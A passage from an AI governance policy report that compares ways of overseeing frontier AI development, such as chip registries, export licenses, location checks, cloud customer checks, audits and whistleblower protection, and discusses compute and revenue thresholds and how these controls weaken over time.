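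Other governments could set up such programs now, but their success depends heavily on how many people know about a secret training run. If 100 people know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 33%. The people running secret projects choose loyal staff, so the real chances could be much lower, and they will fall further if AI systems take over more of the work.

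The price of electricity does not directly affect any of these methods. But if cheap power drew data centers to a few countries, auditors might have trouble getting access, and local staff might have no legal protection.

### Should rules apply to the model or the developer?

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues for starting with the model. Dangerous capabilities belong to a particular model and are just as dangerous whoever the developer is. The article would use training compute only as a first filter, which would also spare universities and small companies.

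Brundage and colleagues make the best argument for looking at the whole company. A model can pass every test and still cause harm if someone steals it, or inside the company before any release. The risk depends on security, hardware and how managers make decisions, and a test of one model cannot assess any of these.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari points out that a modest model can become powerful when someone builds it into an agent, a system that uses tools and acts on its own. The company that does this may not be the one that developed the model.

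A threshold based on training compute can miss a large company that learns to train dangerous models with less compute, while one based on revenue can miss a new company with a huge model. California's stricter duties currently apply only to companies that have both high revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so they miss both cases.

It would be better to apply those duties to a developer that meets either condition. Revenue alone would then be a poor test, since it would cover supermarkets and oil companies, and spending on AI research would be more suitable. Brundage and colleagues' definition of the frontier could also help. It covers general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, so it changes as the technology improves and doesn't need a FLOP figure.

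### Do these methods get weaker over time as well?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and better algorithms have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, and that people will get around any single control. This is a good reason not to rely on chips alone. But monitoring methods weaken at different speeds and for different reasons, and cheaper electricity is not a major reason for any of them.

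Smuggling is the easiest problem to fix. Location checks would make it more expensive, and governments can close particular loopholes, as the United States did with remote access in November. McGuire notes that American rules still don't prohibit chip sales to the US branches of Chinese companies, which leaves another loophole open.

Dispersed chipmaking would be harder to reverse, but it is developing slowly. If China made many more chips, a registry would need China's cooperation to cover them. Barnett also considers a new way of making chips without huge factories, but thinks this is unlikely in the near term.

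The falling amount of compute needed to train a model of a given capability is the most serious problem for hardware controls. Limits built into chips might take five and a half to eight years to become widespread. If the compute needed kept falling threefold a year, it would fall 420-fold to 6,600-fold in that time. A developer could then match the reference run's model in 90 days with between 5 and 77 H100s. The rate might slow, and the biggest developers would have far stronger models by then. Even so, hardware controls can only delay the spread of today's capabilities, though the delay gives governments and companies time to prepare defenses. The controls can keep working for the largest runs.

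Openly released models are the hardest to oversee. They need only a few chips to run, and Barnett points out that proving every copy is gone may be impossible. Ansari finds that fifteen of twenty methods for overseeing models in use already have working commercial technology. However, users who modify an open model can remove any safeguards inside it, and none of the twenty methods is adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself.

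### Which methods cover each other's gaps?

| Method | Cheap grid power | Cheap on-site power | Cheap power in only a few countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | More resales to record | More resales to record | Old chips move to those countries |
| Export licenses | No change | No change | More applications for those countries |
| Location checks | No change | No change | No change |
| Cloud customer checks | More small providers | More small providers | More providers abroad |
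| Limits built into chips | Old chips without limits last longer | Old chips without limits last longer | Old chips without limits last longer there |
| Inspection of declared sites | No change | Inspectors need their own power meter | More sites need a host government's consent |
| Revenue test | No change | No change | No change |
| Research-spending test | Spending falls slightly | Spending falls slightly | Spending falls slightly for developers there |
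| Capability evaluations | No change | No change | No change |
| Disclosures and incident reports | No change | No change | No change if the home country's law applies |
| Third-party audits | No change | No change | Auditors may lack access to sites abroad |
| Whistleblower protection | No change | No change | Staff abroad may lack protection |

A chip registry works best with location checks and surprise inspections. The registry records where a chip should be, a timed signal confirms that it is in the right region, and an inspector can confirm which building it is in and what it is doing. If a chip stops responding to location checks, inspectors can use the registry to find the owner they need to visit. IAPS also recommends combining location checks with a central registry.

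Export licenses need customer checks because a company that can't buy chips may try to rent them. Customer checks also fill the main gap in location checks, which don't identify the user. Together, the three measures might have exposed Megaspeed earlier if someone had investigated its owners and customers.

Audits are much stronger when auditors can compare a company's claims with outside records. Suppose a registry shows that a developer has 100,000 H100s, but its declared work accounts for only 60,000. Auditors can ask about the other 40,000, which are enough for a reference run. Whistleblowers can help expose a false answer.

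Governments that can afford only a few of these methods could sensibly start with a chip registry, cloud customer checks, audits and whistleblower protection. None needs new chip technology, and they draw on different sources: manufacturers, cloud companies, independent experts and employees. They would still miss small training runs on unregistered chips. A dangerous model also couldn't be recalled once its developer had published it, so evaluations and audits need to happen before release.
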